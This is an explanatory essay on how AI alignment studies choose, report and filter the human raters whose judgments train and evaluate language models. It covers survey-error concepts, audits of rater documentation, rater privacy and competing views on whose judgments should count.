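# Whose judgments count in AI alignment data: how studies define, recruit and report their raters, and how far the results generalise

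## What a target population is and where human judgments enter alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of that effort relies on human judgments. A developer pays people to write good answers, say which of two responses is better or flag a response as harmful, then uses this data to train or test a model. Researchers call these people annotators, labellers or crowdworkers, and the term "rater" includes all of them.

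A study's target population is the group of people its conclusion is about, usually a much larger group than the few dozen or few thousand raters who stand in for it. The term comes from survey research, where a target population normally exists as a description ("all adults in Massachusetts") rather than a list of names, as Drechsler and Bailie (2026) explain in *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data*. For a chatbot, the description could be "people who use it regularly" or "people whom its answers affect", and these groups may want different things. Even specialists tend to put off the choice. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) urge AI developers to learn from survey research but admit in a footnote that they have glossed over which population they mean.

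### How human judgments reach a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it can also reproduce abusive and false material from that text. Human judgments enter after this stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents in unusual detail how they were used to train InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3.

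OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the work platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. These raters first wrote the responses a good assistant would give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. The raters then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one rater each.

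The comparisons train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response raters would prefer. It gives each response A a score r(A), and the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of A. In a panel where only 40 prefer A, the gap is the same size but favours B. The formula has one score per response and no term for the rater, so it treats all raters as sharing one set of preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences between raters can leave a model poorly aligned with its intended target population. It argues that the central difficulty for statisticians is deciding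 what to estimate.

In the last step, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the language model is trained to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular shortcut leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train the language model on the comparisons directly, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. This makes the computation much simpler, but the result still depends on whose comparisons are used.

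Written principles can replace some of the raters. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote about ten short principles and had a model use them to criticise and revise its own responses. A model then judged which of two responses fitted a principle better, and these verdicts replaced human labels for harm. Raters still compared responses for helpfulness and evaluated the finished model. The researchers picked the principles themselves, in what they call a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", so a handful of authors, rather than raters, set the standard for harm. The researchers thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo this selection.

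Human judgments also enter when models are evaluated. OpenAI's contractors, from the same team that had written the demonstrations and ranked the training responses, preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, instead ranks models by visitors' votes. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a prompt, reads two responses without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported more than 240,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena*, and the count had passed 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The platform chooses which models each visitor compares, but the voters are self-selected.

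Today's leading developers do not fully disclose how they combine these sources of judgment. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models and that product users supply some through buttons in the apps. It describes the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models as unknown.

Somebody decides who writes the demonstrations, compares outputs, drafts the principles and evaluates the model. Somebody also decides whose prompts the raters see, though this choice is less visible. For InstructGPT, most prompts came from customers on OpenAI's own test site, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its employees. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so the researchers'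 own preferences also influenced the data.

### From target population to retained ratings

Several steps separate the target population from the figures in a paper, and each can leave people out. The researcher first needs a sampling frame, which is a list or platform from which to draw raters. The invited raters are the people in the frame who get the chance to take part, and those who accept and do the work form the panel. The researcher then usually discards some of the panel's work, and only the remaining ratings, called the retained ratings, reach the model or the results table.

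Coverage error is a mismatch between the target population and the sampling frame. Drechsler and Bailie distinguish undercoverage, where the frame misses people who belong to the population, from overcoverage, where it includes people who do not. Undercoverage biases the results only if the missing people would have judged differently, which is why Bit by Bit's *Representation*, part of an online textbook on social research, separates coverage error from coverage bias.

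Sampling error arises when the researcher invites only part of the frame. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts survey theory to data from online platforms, divides this error into a random part, which is due to chance, and a systematic part, which arises when the selection method favours some people over others. The random part shrinks as the sample grows, and it is typically the only error that a published margin of error covers.

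Non-response error comes from invited people who decline or give up. Eckman and colleagues explain that it matters when whatever makes a person likely to take part also makes that person likely to give a certain answer. In their hypothetical example, a cyclist who is fed up with cars in the bike lane is more likely than most to accept a job labelling photographs of possible bike-lane violations, and more likely to see a violation in an ambiguous photograph.

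Filtering error enters at the end, when researchers discard raters who fail a quality check or answer oddly. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) lists whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected responses as one of the decisions developers face. This filtering can change results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

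All of these are errors of representation, in which a study has the wrong people or the right people in the wrong proportions. Measurement error is separate and can occur even with a perfect sample. *Big data, big problems* (2021) gives the main types: a question that measures something other than what the researcher intended, a question that respondents misunderstand, and mistakes in cleaning and coding the answers. Rating tasks are prone to measurement error. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters looked for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Putting the two questions on separate screens instead of one led raters to report more of both.

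Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings are not preferences, since people will answer questions they have never thought about. If so, researchers should check that ratings measure preferences before asking whether the raters are representative, because random clicks don't show what a population prefers, even when the sample is representative. That seems right, but the remedy of dropping inconsistent raters can make a panel less like the population while making it more consistent.

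Rating differs from a survey because a pollster estimates a figure for a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while a developer wants a model that predicts judgments on responses nobody has rated yet. Eckman and colleagues accept this difference and conclude that a single label need not mirror the public, but that the dataset as a whole should still reflect the population's views. How much the choice of raters matters also depends on the task. Whether a photograph shows a bicycle depends little on who is looking, though people sometimes disagree even about that. RLHF mostly collects opinions, such as which of two responses is more helpful or more offensive.

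### The 1936 Literary Digest poll

The standard warning about sampling frames is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The American magazine had predicted the winners of the previous four presidential elections by posting out mock ballots and counting those that came back. That year it posted about 10 million, mostly to names from telephone directories and car registration lists, and received nearly 2.4 million. It printed the results "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". In the final count, reproduced on the website History Matters, the Republican Alf Landon had 1,293,669 votes and President Franklin Roosevelt had 972,897, but Roosevelt won the election with about 61% of the vote.

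The target population was the electorate, and the frame was the list of 10 million. Bit by Bit points out that there was no sampling error, because the magazine wrote to everyone on the list. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the actual error was nearly 20 points.

The *Literary Digest*'s sampling frame was skewed, but on Lusinchi's figures non-response contributed more to the poll's error. Most textbooks blame the frame because people with telephones and cars during the Depression were better off and leaned Republican. *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) uses a May 1937 poll in which Gallup asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. Leaving other candidates aside, Roosevelt took 62.5% of the real vote. He would have had 56.6% if everyone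 on the *Digest*'s list had replied, and he got 42.9% from those who did. On these figures, the frame accounts for 5.9 points of the error and non-response for 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

It is uncertain how much of the error came from the list and how much from non-response. Peverill Squire, who used the same Gallup poll in 1988 without reweighting it, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. The poll is weak evidence, since 64% of those who remembered getting a ballot said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. But both analyses agree that if everyone on the *Digest*'s unrepresentative list had replied, the magazine would have predicted the right winner. In *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, Lohr and Brick (2017) found that weighting the replies by how people had voted in 1932 would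 also have pointed to Roosevelt, but would have left a very large bias.

The same caution applies to Chatbot Arena's 3 million votes. Chiang and colleagues found that its visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This is good evidence that visitors vote carefully, but much weaker evidence that they resemble any particular population.

### A health-service chatbot, link by link

Suppose a national health service wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. The developer has two versions, one that gives a short answer and a telephone number and one that gives a long explanation. To choose between them, the developer pays workers on an online platform to compare the responses.

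| Link | In this study | Error on the way there |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 40 million adults who may use the service | |
| Sampling frame | 60,000 platform members living in the country | Coverage: the platform has few members who are very old, very ill or rarely online |
| Invited raters | 4,000 members with high approval scores who log in that week | Sampling: frequent, experienced workers get the invitation |
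| Panel | 500 members who accept and finish | Non-response: people who dislike chatbots, or dread medical topics, pass it by |
| Retained ratings | The work of 430 members who pass a timed attention check | Filtering: slow readers and people working in a second language fail more often |

Even the first row of the table depends on a decision about whether to count people whom the system affects indirectly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that takes notes for physicians and affects patients who never use it. Here, the people affected indirectly would include carers and the nurses who answer the phone number in the short version. If their judgments count, the target population is larger than the one in the table.

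There would also be measurement error. Most of the 430 raters are healthy and have to imagine having the symptom in the prompt. If they are asked "Which answer is better?", one rater may judge the prose and another may judge whether a frightened person would know what to do next.

Now suppose 62% of the retained raters prefer the long version, and the developer's paper reports that "patients prefer detailed answers". The stated population is the group that a paper says or implies its result describes, which here is patients. The represented population is the group to which the result can be extended, given how the raters entered the sample. Here it is something like "platform members who take on tasks of this kind and pass a timed check". Because the 430 raters are not a random sample, extending the result even to the platform's other 59,570 members requires assuming that they would have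 judged as the 430 did.

The gap can reverse the finding. Suppose 70% of patients judge like the panel, but the other 30%, whom the platform hardly reaches, mostly want the telephone number, and only 20% of them prefer the long version. Support among all patients is then 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 20%, or 49.4%, which is no longer a majority. Recruiting ten times as many raters from the same platform would estimate the 62% more precisely but would not close the gap. The developer could close it by writing "platform members" instead of "patients", which would be accurate but of limited use to a health service.

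The InstructGPT paper has "human feedback" in its title, but Ouyang and colleagues state fairly candidly that their method aligns the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". They also recruited new raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The new raters had not taken the screening test but came from the same vendors. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that the screening did not produce the result, but almost no evidence about people whom those vendors do not reach.

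## Finding out whose judgments a study used

Few researchers are as open as Ouyang and colleagues about whose preferences their model follows. Three surveys of large sets of papers checked how often authors describe their raters or the people they want a model to follow, and a fourth covers the documents that companies publish with their commercial models. All four found large gaps in reporting, although several of the headline figures are less reliable than they appear.

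### Whether alignment papers name a population

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, asked whose values alignment researchers have in mind. They chose four much-cited papers, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Five co-authors answered 13 questions about the remaining papers, such as whether the researchers define "value" and whether they identify which humans' values they are aligning to. Two people coded each paper.

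By their count, 91% of the papers name no specific group of humans, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 82% use preferences in place of values.

The 91% covers different situations. Some authors deliberately, and reasonably, leave the choice of people to whoever uses their method. For example, Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 research agenda by Leike and colleagues, who call their method "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" and to the user's preferences, provided someone supplies enough feedback. Some of the 94 are literature surveys, which have no raters to describe. The omission matters more when researchers collect judgments from particular people and present the result as what humans want. Smart and colleagues don't separate these cases, so the 91% can't be read as the share of rating studies that leave out who the raters were.

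The coding itself also needs checking. On whether a paper states whose values it follows, the coders agreed 80.1% of the time. But two people who answer "no" to nearly everything will agree often, whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

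A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For this question it was only 0.30.

If every answer was a yes or a no and each coder answered "no" for 83% of the papers, they would agree by chance on 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72% of papers. Kappa would then be (0.801 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.29, which is close to the published figure. In this rough reconstruction, both coders answered "no" for about 73% of the papers, both answered "yes" for about 7%, and they disagreed on the other 20%. Even if every disputed paper did name a population, nearly three-quarters of the papers would not, so the broad finding still holds. The exact figure of 91% is much less certain, and the coding does not reliably identify the papers that do name a population.

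Smart and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many papers reported the size of their rater panel. They write that only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and also that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers are the remaining 23%, the audit would need about 126 papers with human raters, more than it contains. The 29 may count coders' answers instead of papers, since each paper had two coders and the audit's charts pool their answers, but this is a guess. The coders also agreed on this question barely more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). Many of the papers probably did leave out the size of their panel, but neither figure is reliable enough to quote as a rate.

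### What authors report about their raters

An earlier audit by Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, looked more closely at the raters. It covered 95 papers found through a keyword search that ended in February 2023 and those papers' references. In 50 of them, researchers had used human feedback to train large language models. Kirk and colleagues judged that only nine of the 50 documented their raters solidly, for example with a demographic breakdown. Some of the others gave an outline, such as the number of raters or the hiring platform, but most did not document their raters.

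Most of the studies used fewer than 100 people, and a small group of them can supply much of the feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, got 80% of its feedback from 20 people. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, five people supplied half. In at least 13 papers, Kirk and colleagues found that researchers had themselves done jobs such as writing example prompts or evaluating outputs.

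Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, ran a much larger audit of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle text. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the field's main venues for terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and kept 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, which contained 2,667 separate rating tasks. Counting tasks makes sense because a researcher may use one panel to build a dataset and another to test a model.

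A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. To check its answers, the researchers coded 72 tasks by hand and settled their disagreements. Gemini matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as pairs of human coders had matched each other (79.2%). That is good enough for totals across thousands of tasks, though any single entry may be wrong.

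The table gives the share of tasks for which authors reported each item. The overall rates for panel size, country, gender, age and politics come from adding up the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Item | All years | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the raters came from | 90.4% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Number of raters | 63.0% | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Full rating instructions | 34.1% | 20.1% | 39.8% |
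| Language proficiency | 24.0% | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training of raters | 18.7% | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Country of residence | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 6.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The 90.4% for recruitment is generous, because authors only had to write that their raters were crowdworkers, students or the authors themselves. From that alone, a reader can't tell which platform the crowdworkers used or which of its members could see the job, so the sampling frame may still be unknown. The 86.5% for raters' expertise is also generous, because it includes tasks that Gemini classed as needing no special expertise, which make up nearly half of the tasks behind the figure.

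The lowest rates are also uncertain. None of the 72 hand-coded tasks reported raters' politics, so the researchers could not test whether Gemini recognises such reports. They warn that all the rates may be too high, because authors who mention human raters in a title or abstract probably describe them more fully than other authors do.

Reporting was not systematically better overall in studies where a rater's background matters most, such as those on hate speech, humour or bias. These studies reported language proficiency and recruitment slightly more often than others, but fewer than 35% stated whether the raters were native speakers.

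The purpose of the task made a bigger difference. Throughout the period, researchers evaluating a model's outputs left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than researchers building a dataset did. This is awkward for readers, because a paper's main claim often depends on an evaluation, as when researchers write that people preferred their model to a rival.

### The 2022 reporting checklist

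In 2022 the organisers of several of these conferences introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors to reflect on their data, their use of raters and the ethics of their work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting then improved. They scored each task by the share of relevant items its authors reported, so a task with 7 of 14 scored 0.5. They left out items that did not apply to a task, such as agreement between raters when there was only one. They counted age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and politics only for subjective tasks.

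They then fitted a trend to the 2018 to 2021 scores, extended it past 2022 and looked for a jump or a change of slope. The scores had been rising steadily before the checklist. They stepped up modestly in 2022, then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

This doesn't show that the checklist was useless, because the study had no comparison group of conferences without one, and four years of data are a weak basis for predicting what would have happened otherwise. Some authors may also have changed their habits already, since NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced the checklist on which this one was based a year earlier. Evaluations, which had thinner reporting, became more common after 2022, but the researchers found that this can't fully explain the slowdown, because scores levelled off for dataset-building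 tasks as well. If the checklist had an effect, it was too small or too gradual to stand out from a trend that was already under way.

### What companies disclose

Developers of commercial models disclose less than they used to. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used the same ten questions to review the public documents for six families of models, including one about how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters. The families were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

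The fullest disclosures date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic both published demographic figures for the raters behind their early models. Chalkidis found nothing from OpenAI on how it hired or selected raters for models after InstructGPT, up to and including GPT-5 in August 2025. For later Claude models, Anthropic wrote that it works with several data platforms and listed the kinds of jobs that their workers do. In 2023 Meta described testing Llama 2 raters on reading, writing and judgment on sensitive topics, but did not say how many raters it used or who they were. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data work on Gemini, but did not make clear whether this includes preference data. For Gemma and Qwen, Chalkidis found no information on rater selection.

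Chalkidis suggests several reasons. Companies may want to protect a competitive advantage, their reports now concentrate on new capabilities, and models generate more of the feedback that people used to provide. If the last reason is the main one, there may be fewer raters to describe. But outsiders can't tell whether a company uses few raters or uses thousands and doesn't mention them.

### Five questions to ask of a paper

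With reporting this patchy, a reader usually has to piece together the panel from details scattered through a paper and its appendices. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. **Who is the conclusion about?** Look in the title, abstract and conclusion for words such as "people", "users" or "human preferences". The group they imply is the stated population.
2. **Whom could the researchers have recruited?** Look for the platform or vendor, the countries and languages it covers, and any entry requirement, such as a minimum approval score.
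3. **Whom did they recruit?** Look for the number of raters and whatever the researchers say about their backgrounds.
4. **Whom did they filter out?** Check for screening tests before the work started and for raters or ratings that the researchers dropped afterwards.
5. **Who did most of the work?** Look for the number of ratings per person. If there is only a total, dividing it by the number of raters gives the average, which may hide a very uneven split.

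A reader should ask these questions separately for each rating task, since different people may have supplied the ratings used to train a model and those used to test it. "Not reported" is a useful answer, because it shows which assumption the conclusion depends on.

InstructGPT is a good case to practise on because its developers answer most of the questions. Ouyang and colleagues answer the first by counting the raters, the researchers and the customers who supplied the prompts among the people whose preferences the model follows. They add that customers may not want what is best for their own users, as when a business wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. They aimed to show that the method can align a model to one reference group for one application, and say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

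The researchers could recruit only contractors on the two platforms who could do the job in English, the language of more than 96% of the data. They kept the team to about 40 so that they could communicate closely with people doing the task full-time. They describe the raters as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and as "clearly not representative" of everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. According to Chalkidis's summary of the paper's appendix, about 53% of the raters were Southeast Asian and 17% American, there were roughly equal numbers of men and women, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. This panel doesn't fit Kirk and colleagues' description of raters across the field as overwhelmingly based in the US. That description must rely heavily on the minority of papers that documented their raters,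 so it may not hold for the rest.

OpenAI designed its screening test to find raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. Part of the test measured how often a candidate's labels agreed with the researchers' own. This checks quality when a task has a correct answer, but on a question such as whether a response is offensive, it also selects people who see things as the researchers do. The researchers' preferences therefore influenced who was on the panel, before raters had read the job's instructions.

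The main text doesn't report how many of the 33,000 prompts each rater ranked. An even split would be about 825 each, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the real split could have been very uneven. Which rater received which prompt matters because most comparisons had a single rater, and two raters agreed only about 73% of the time. A second rater might well have chosen the other response in roughly a quarter of the comparisons.

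The represented population is therefore something like English-speaking contractors from two vendors who broadly share OpenAI researchers' view of sensitive content. Even that assumes the 40 raters are typical of such contractors.

### Reporting raters without exposing them

Readers could find these details much more easily if researchers reported them in a standard form. One option is a data statement, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018 for documenting the demographic and linguistic context of a dataset. Kirk and colleagues recommend using one to describe raters' backgrounds, and attaching a pseudonymous identifier, such as "rater 17", to every piece of feedback. Anyone could then work out which raters gave most of the feedback, or check whether a result depends on a handful of people, without learning their names.

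Kunilovskaya and colleagues propose a minimum for every rating task:

- how the researchers recruited the raters, how many there were, and what they paid them
- how many items the raters judged, and how many raters judged each item
- the raters' training, expertise and proficiency in the language
- the quality checks and the full instructions.

For subjective tasks they add relevant background, such as age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation.

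Publishing such details could expose the raters. Many are freelancers, and they may not want clients or neighbours to know their politics or that they spend their days reading abusive text. The risk is greatest in small panels. For a 2023 study of online attacks, Haber and colleagues hired 14 raters and published totals for nationality, ethnicity, gender, age and language. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce parts of that study as an example of comprehensive reporting. Several ethnicities had only one rater, so someone who knew that an acquaintance had worked on the project could perhaps pick that person out.

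Linking the characteristics for each rater is riskier still. Two genders, four age bands and five countries make 40 combinations, so a panel of 40 has on average one rater per combination. A file that listed all three characteristics for each rater would single out many of them. If the file also contained their ratings, it would reveal what each of them thought of every response.

Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing separate totals for each characteristic, merging very small groups and letting raters decline to answer, as at least one of Haber and colleagues' raters did. They can also release the pseudonymous ratings without the background details, and give the linked version only to people who agree to protect it. With these precautions, outsiders can no longer freely check whether, say, older women judged differently from the rest of the panel. Kunilovskaya and colleagues write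 that nobody should press authors to collect sensitive data when it is unnecessary, unsafe or ethically inappropriate, and that researchers should respect raters' privacy and consent.

Privacy is a good reason to be careful about reporting raters' age, ethnicity and politics, but it explains little of the missing information that the audits found. Researchers could publish the number of raters, the hiring platform, the screening test and the instructions without compromising anyone's privacy. Yet they gave full instructions for only 34.1% of tasks and mentioned any training for only 18.7%.

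## Deciding whose judgments should count

Researchers can report every detail of a panel and still have recruited the wrong people. Who the right people are depends on what their judgments are for, which researchers seldom make explicit. Coyne argues that raters can play three roles. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, so that the designers should follow their verdict because of whom they represent, much as a government follows a legislature.

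### What each role requires

A rater in the extension role tries to answer as the designers would. The best recruits are therefore people who think like the designers or can imitate them, and the best instructions are a written policy with worked examples. The designers can check the work against their own answers. Any disagreement is the rater's mistake, so the designers can overrule it. InstructGPT's panel mostly fits this description. Coyne notes that its screening test had a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers.

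If raters are judging a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, the researcher needs people who are likely to know. When they disagree, somebody is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show who. A majority vote can help, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of a panel of 11 will be right about 92% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, and adding more raters like these makes it less accurate still. The calculation also doesn't hold for raters who all believe the same myth, because their errors aren't independent.

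When the goal is instead to measure a community's opinion, researchers usually sample its members, though they could hire a few people who know the community unusually well. Disagreement among raters is then part of the finding. If 30% of a community finds a joke offensive, a panel that agreed unanimously would be a bad sample of it. Removing raters because they disagree with each other or with the study's designers would distort the estimate. The reward model should also learn that 30% find the joke offensive, since a simple "not offensive" label would discard that information.

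Raters with authority give the designers a reason to act even when the designers think the verdict is mistaken. According to Coyne, raters have this authority only if the panel is a random or representative selection of the population and the company agrees to be bound by it. The instructions should tell raters what their answers will decide, for example by asking whether the system should be able to produce a given reply. Raters can legitimately disagree, so somebody has to choose a rule for settling disagreements. Majority rule is the default, but a small group with unusual needs could lose every vote.

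Authority is the hardest role to give raters in practice, because the company writes the questions, pays the raters and can ignore the result. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone. That works only if the company commits itself to the raters' verdict before seeing it. One of the two papers that Coyne places in this category doesn't obviously meet the conditions for authority. In "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, whoever uses the method decides which groups of raters will determine the result and in what proportions. If the developer makes that choice, the jury seems to have no authority beyond the developer's own.

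Some combinations make sense, such as evidence with authority. People accept a court jury's verdict partly because jurors tend to get the facts right and partly because the court chose them at random. Extension and authority, however, contradict each other. A developer that drops raters for disagreeing with it, then advertises the result as the public's view, has kept control while appearing to share responsibility for any harm.

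Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate ratings for separate questions: extension for matters of style, evidence for accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies. This would cost more than asking one panel which reply is better. It also doesn't settle how to weigh the ratings when, for example, the most accurate reply is also the most offensive. Coyne accepts that a role must be chosen for that question too.

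### An offensive reply under each role

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the words of a popular song, and the reply includes a slur in full. The developer shows the reply to 100 raters, and 30 object, including eight of the ten raters who belong to the group the slur targets. For each role, the table sets out what the developer should have done and what the 30 objections mean.

| Role | Who should judge | What to ask | What the 30 objections mean |
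|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who have learned the company's policy | "Does this break our rule on slurs?" | 30 mistakes, if the policy allows quotation |
| Evidence about harm | People with varied experience of such slurs | "Would this reply hurt you or people you know?" | The eight from the targeted group are the most informative |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample of the community | "Do you find this offensive?" | About 30% of the community is offended |
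| Authority | A random sample of the population | "Should the chatbot be able to write this?" | 30 votes for a ban, which fails under majority rule |

In practice the four questions would get different answers, so a developer could not collect one set of ratings and choose a role afterwards. Even with identical answers, the training data would differ between roles. The reply would count as acceptable under extension, as 30% offensive under community opinion, and perhaps as 80% harmful if the developer relied on the targeted group.

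Coyne would treat this as a question about community opinion, because only the way people take a word makes it offensive. That seems right for judging whether the reply is offensive, but what the chatbot should do about it is a separate decision. Coyne's approach also leaves the developer to choose which community's opinion counts when 30% of the whole panel objects but 80% of the targeted group does.

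### Six candidate populations

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) uses "standing" to mean having one's views included when people decide what ethics an AI system should follow. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that it makes little sense to call a system aligned without saying for whom, because a system that serves its developers or users well may still be badly aligned for other people it affects.

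**Designers** have a claim because they build the system and their company's reputation depends on how it behaves. Coyne adds that when developers make the decisions, it is clear whom to hold responsible for harm, whereas a developer that defers to a panel can blame the panel. These are good reasons to let a company choose its chatbot's tone, but much weaker reasons to let it settle moral questions for millions of people. Baum quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2004 that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

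**Domain experts** are the obvious choice when a mistake could be dangerous and most people would not notice it, but their expertise may not cover the whole question. A pharmacist knows how often a drug causes nausea, but not whether a given patient would accept nausea in return for less pain. It is even less clear who the experts on morality are. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Few people would want a model to learn this, however careful the reasoning. Gabriel (2020) objects more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not reliably persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them.

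**Current users** know what they need from a product, and a developer can reach them cheaply. But what benefits them may harm other people. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to go. Driving faster saves them time, but the pollution affects everyone else. One study found that the way a self-driving car is programmed could change its energy efficiency per mile by 13%, which would add up across a global fleet. Users can also teach a system bad behaviour. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter and was soon posting obscenities. A panel of current users also leaves out everyone who tried the product, found it useless and stopped.

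**Everyone affected** by a decision should have a say in it, according to what political theorists call the all-affected principle. This is probably the most widely shared idea of a fair procedure, and it deals with the problem of the polluting car. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from this principle in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Ideally, they would consider the preferences of everyone an AI system affects. Since that is usually impractical, they suggest choosing a representative subset, letting everyone affected elect representatives, or letting each person delegate their say to someone else.

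It is hard to work out who is affected before making the decision. In the health-service example, short replies with a telephone number would mean more work for the nurses who answer the calls. Long replies would spare the nurses but put more patients at risk of misreading the advice. Who is affected therefore depends partly on which version the service chooses, which is the question it wanted those people to answer. The service could count everyone either version might affect, but for a chatbot available worldwide, that could be nearly everybody. Political theorists call the question of who belongs to the deciding group the boundary problem, and Baum notes that standing raises a similar problem.

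Some of those affected can't take part. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and Baum thinks leaving them out may matter little if their parents have a say. People not yet born have no such protection, although they may greatly outnumber everyone alive today. Animals are affected too, for example when robots manage livestock. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and animals. Somebody would have to choose those representatives, and it would be hard to check how well they did the job. Baum also considers giving standing to sufficiently advanced AI systems, but people could make so many copies of these systems that the copies outvoted everyone else.

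**Residents of a jurisdiction** are much easier to define. They share laws, courts and ways of settling disputes, and researchers can usually use a census to work out what a representative panel would look like. Gabriel sees the appeal of aligning AI with the principles of justice that a society endorses, because people then live under rules they have accepted. Critics of American software that makes parole recommendations, for instance, have judged it by ideas of fairness central to American criminal justice. But a majority can support an oppressive practice, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how AI treats the people in it. Gabriel also doubts that developers can easily divide a global technology into national versions.

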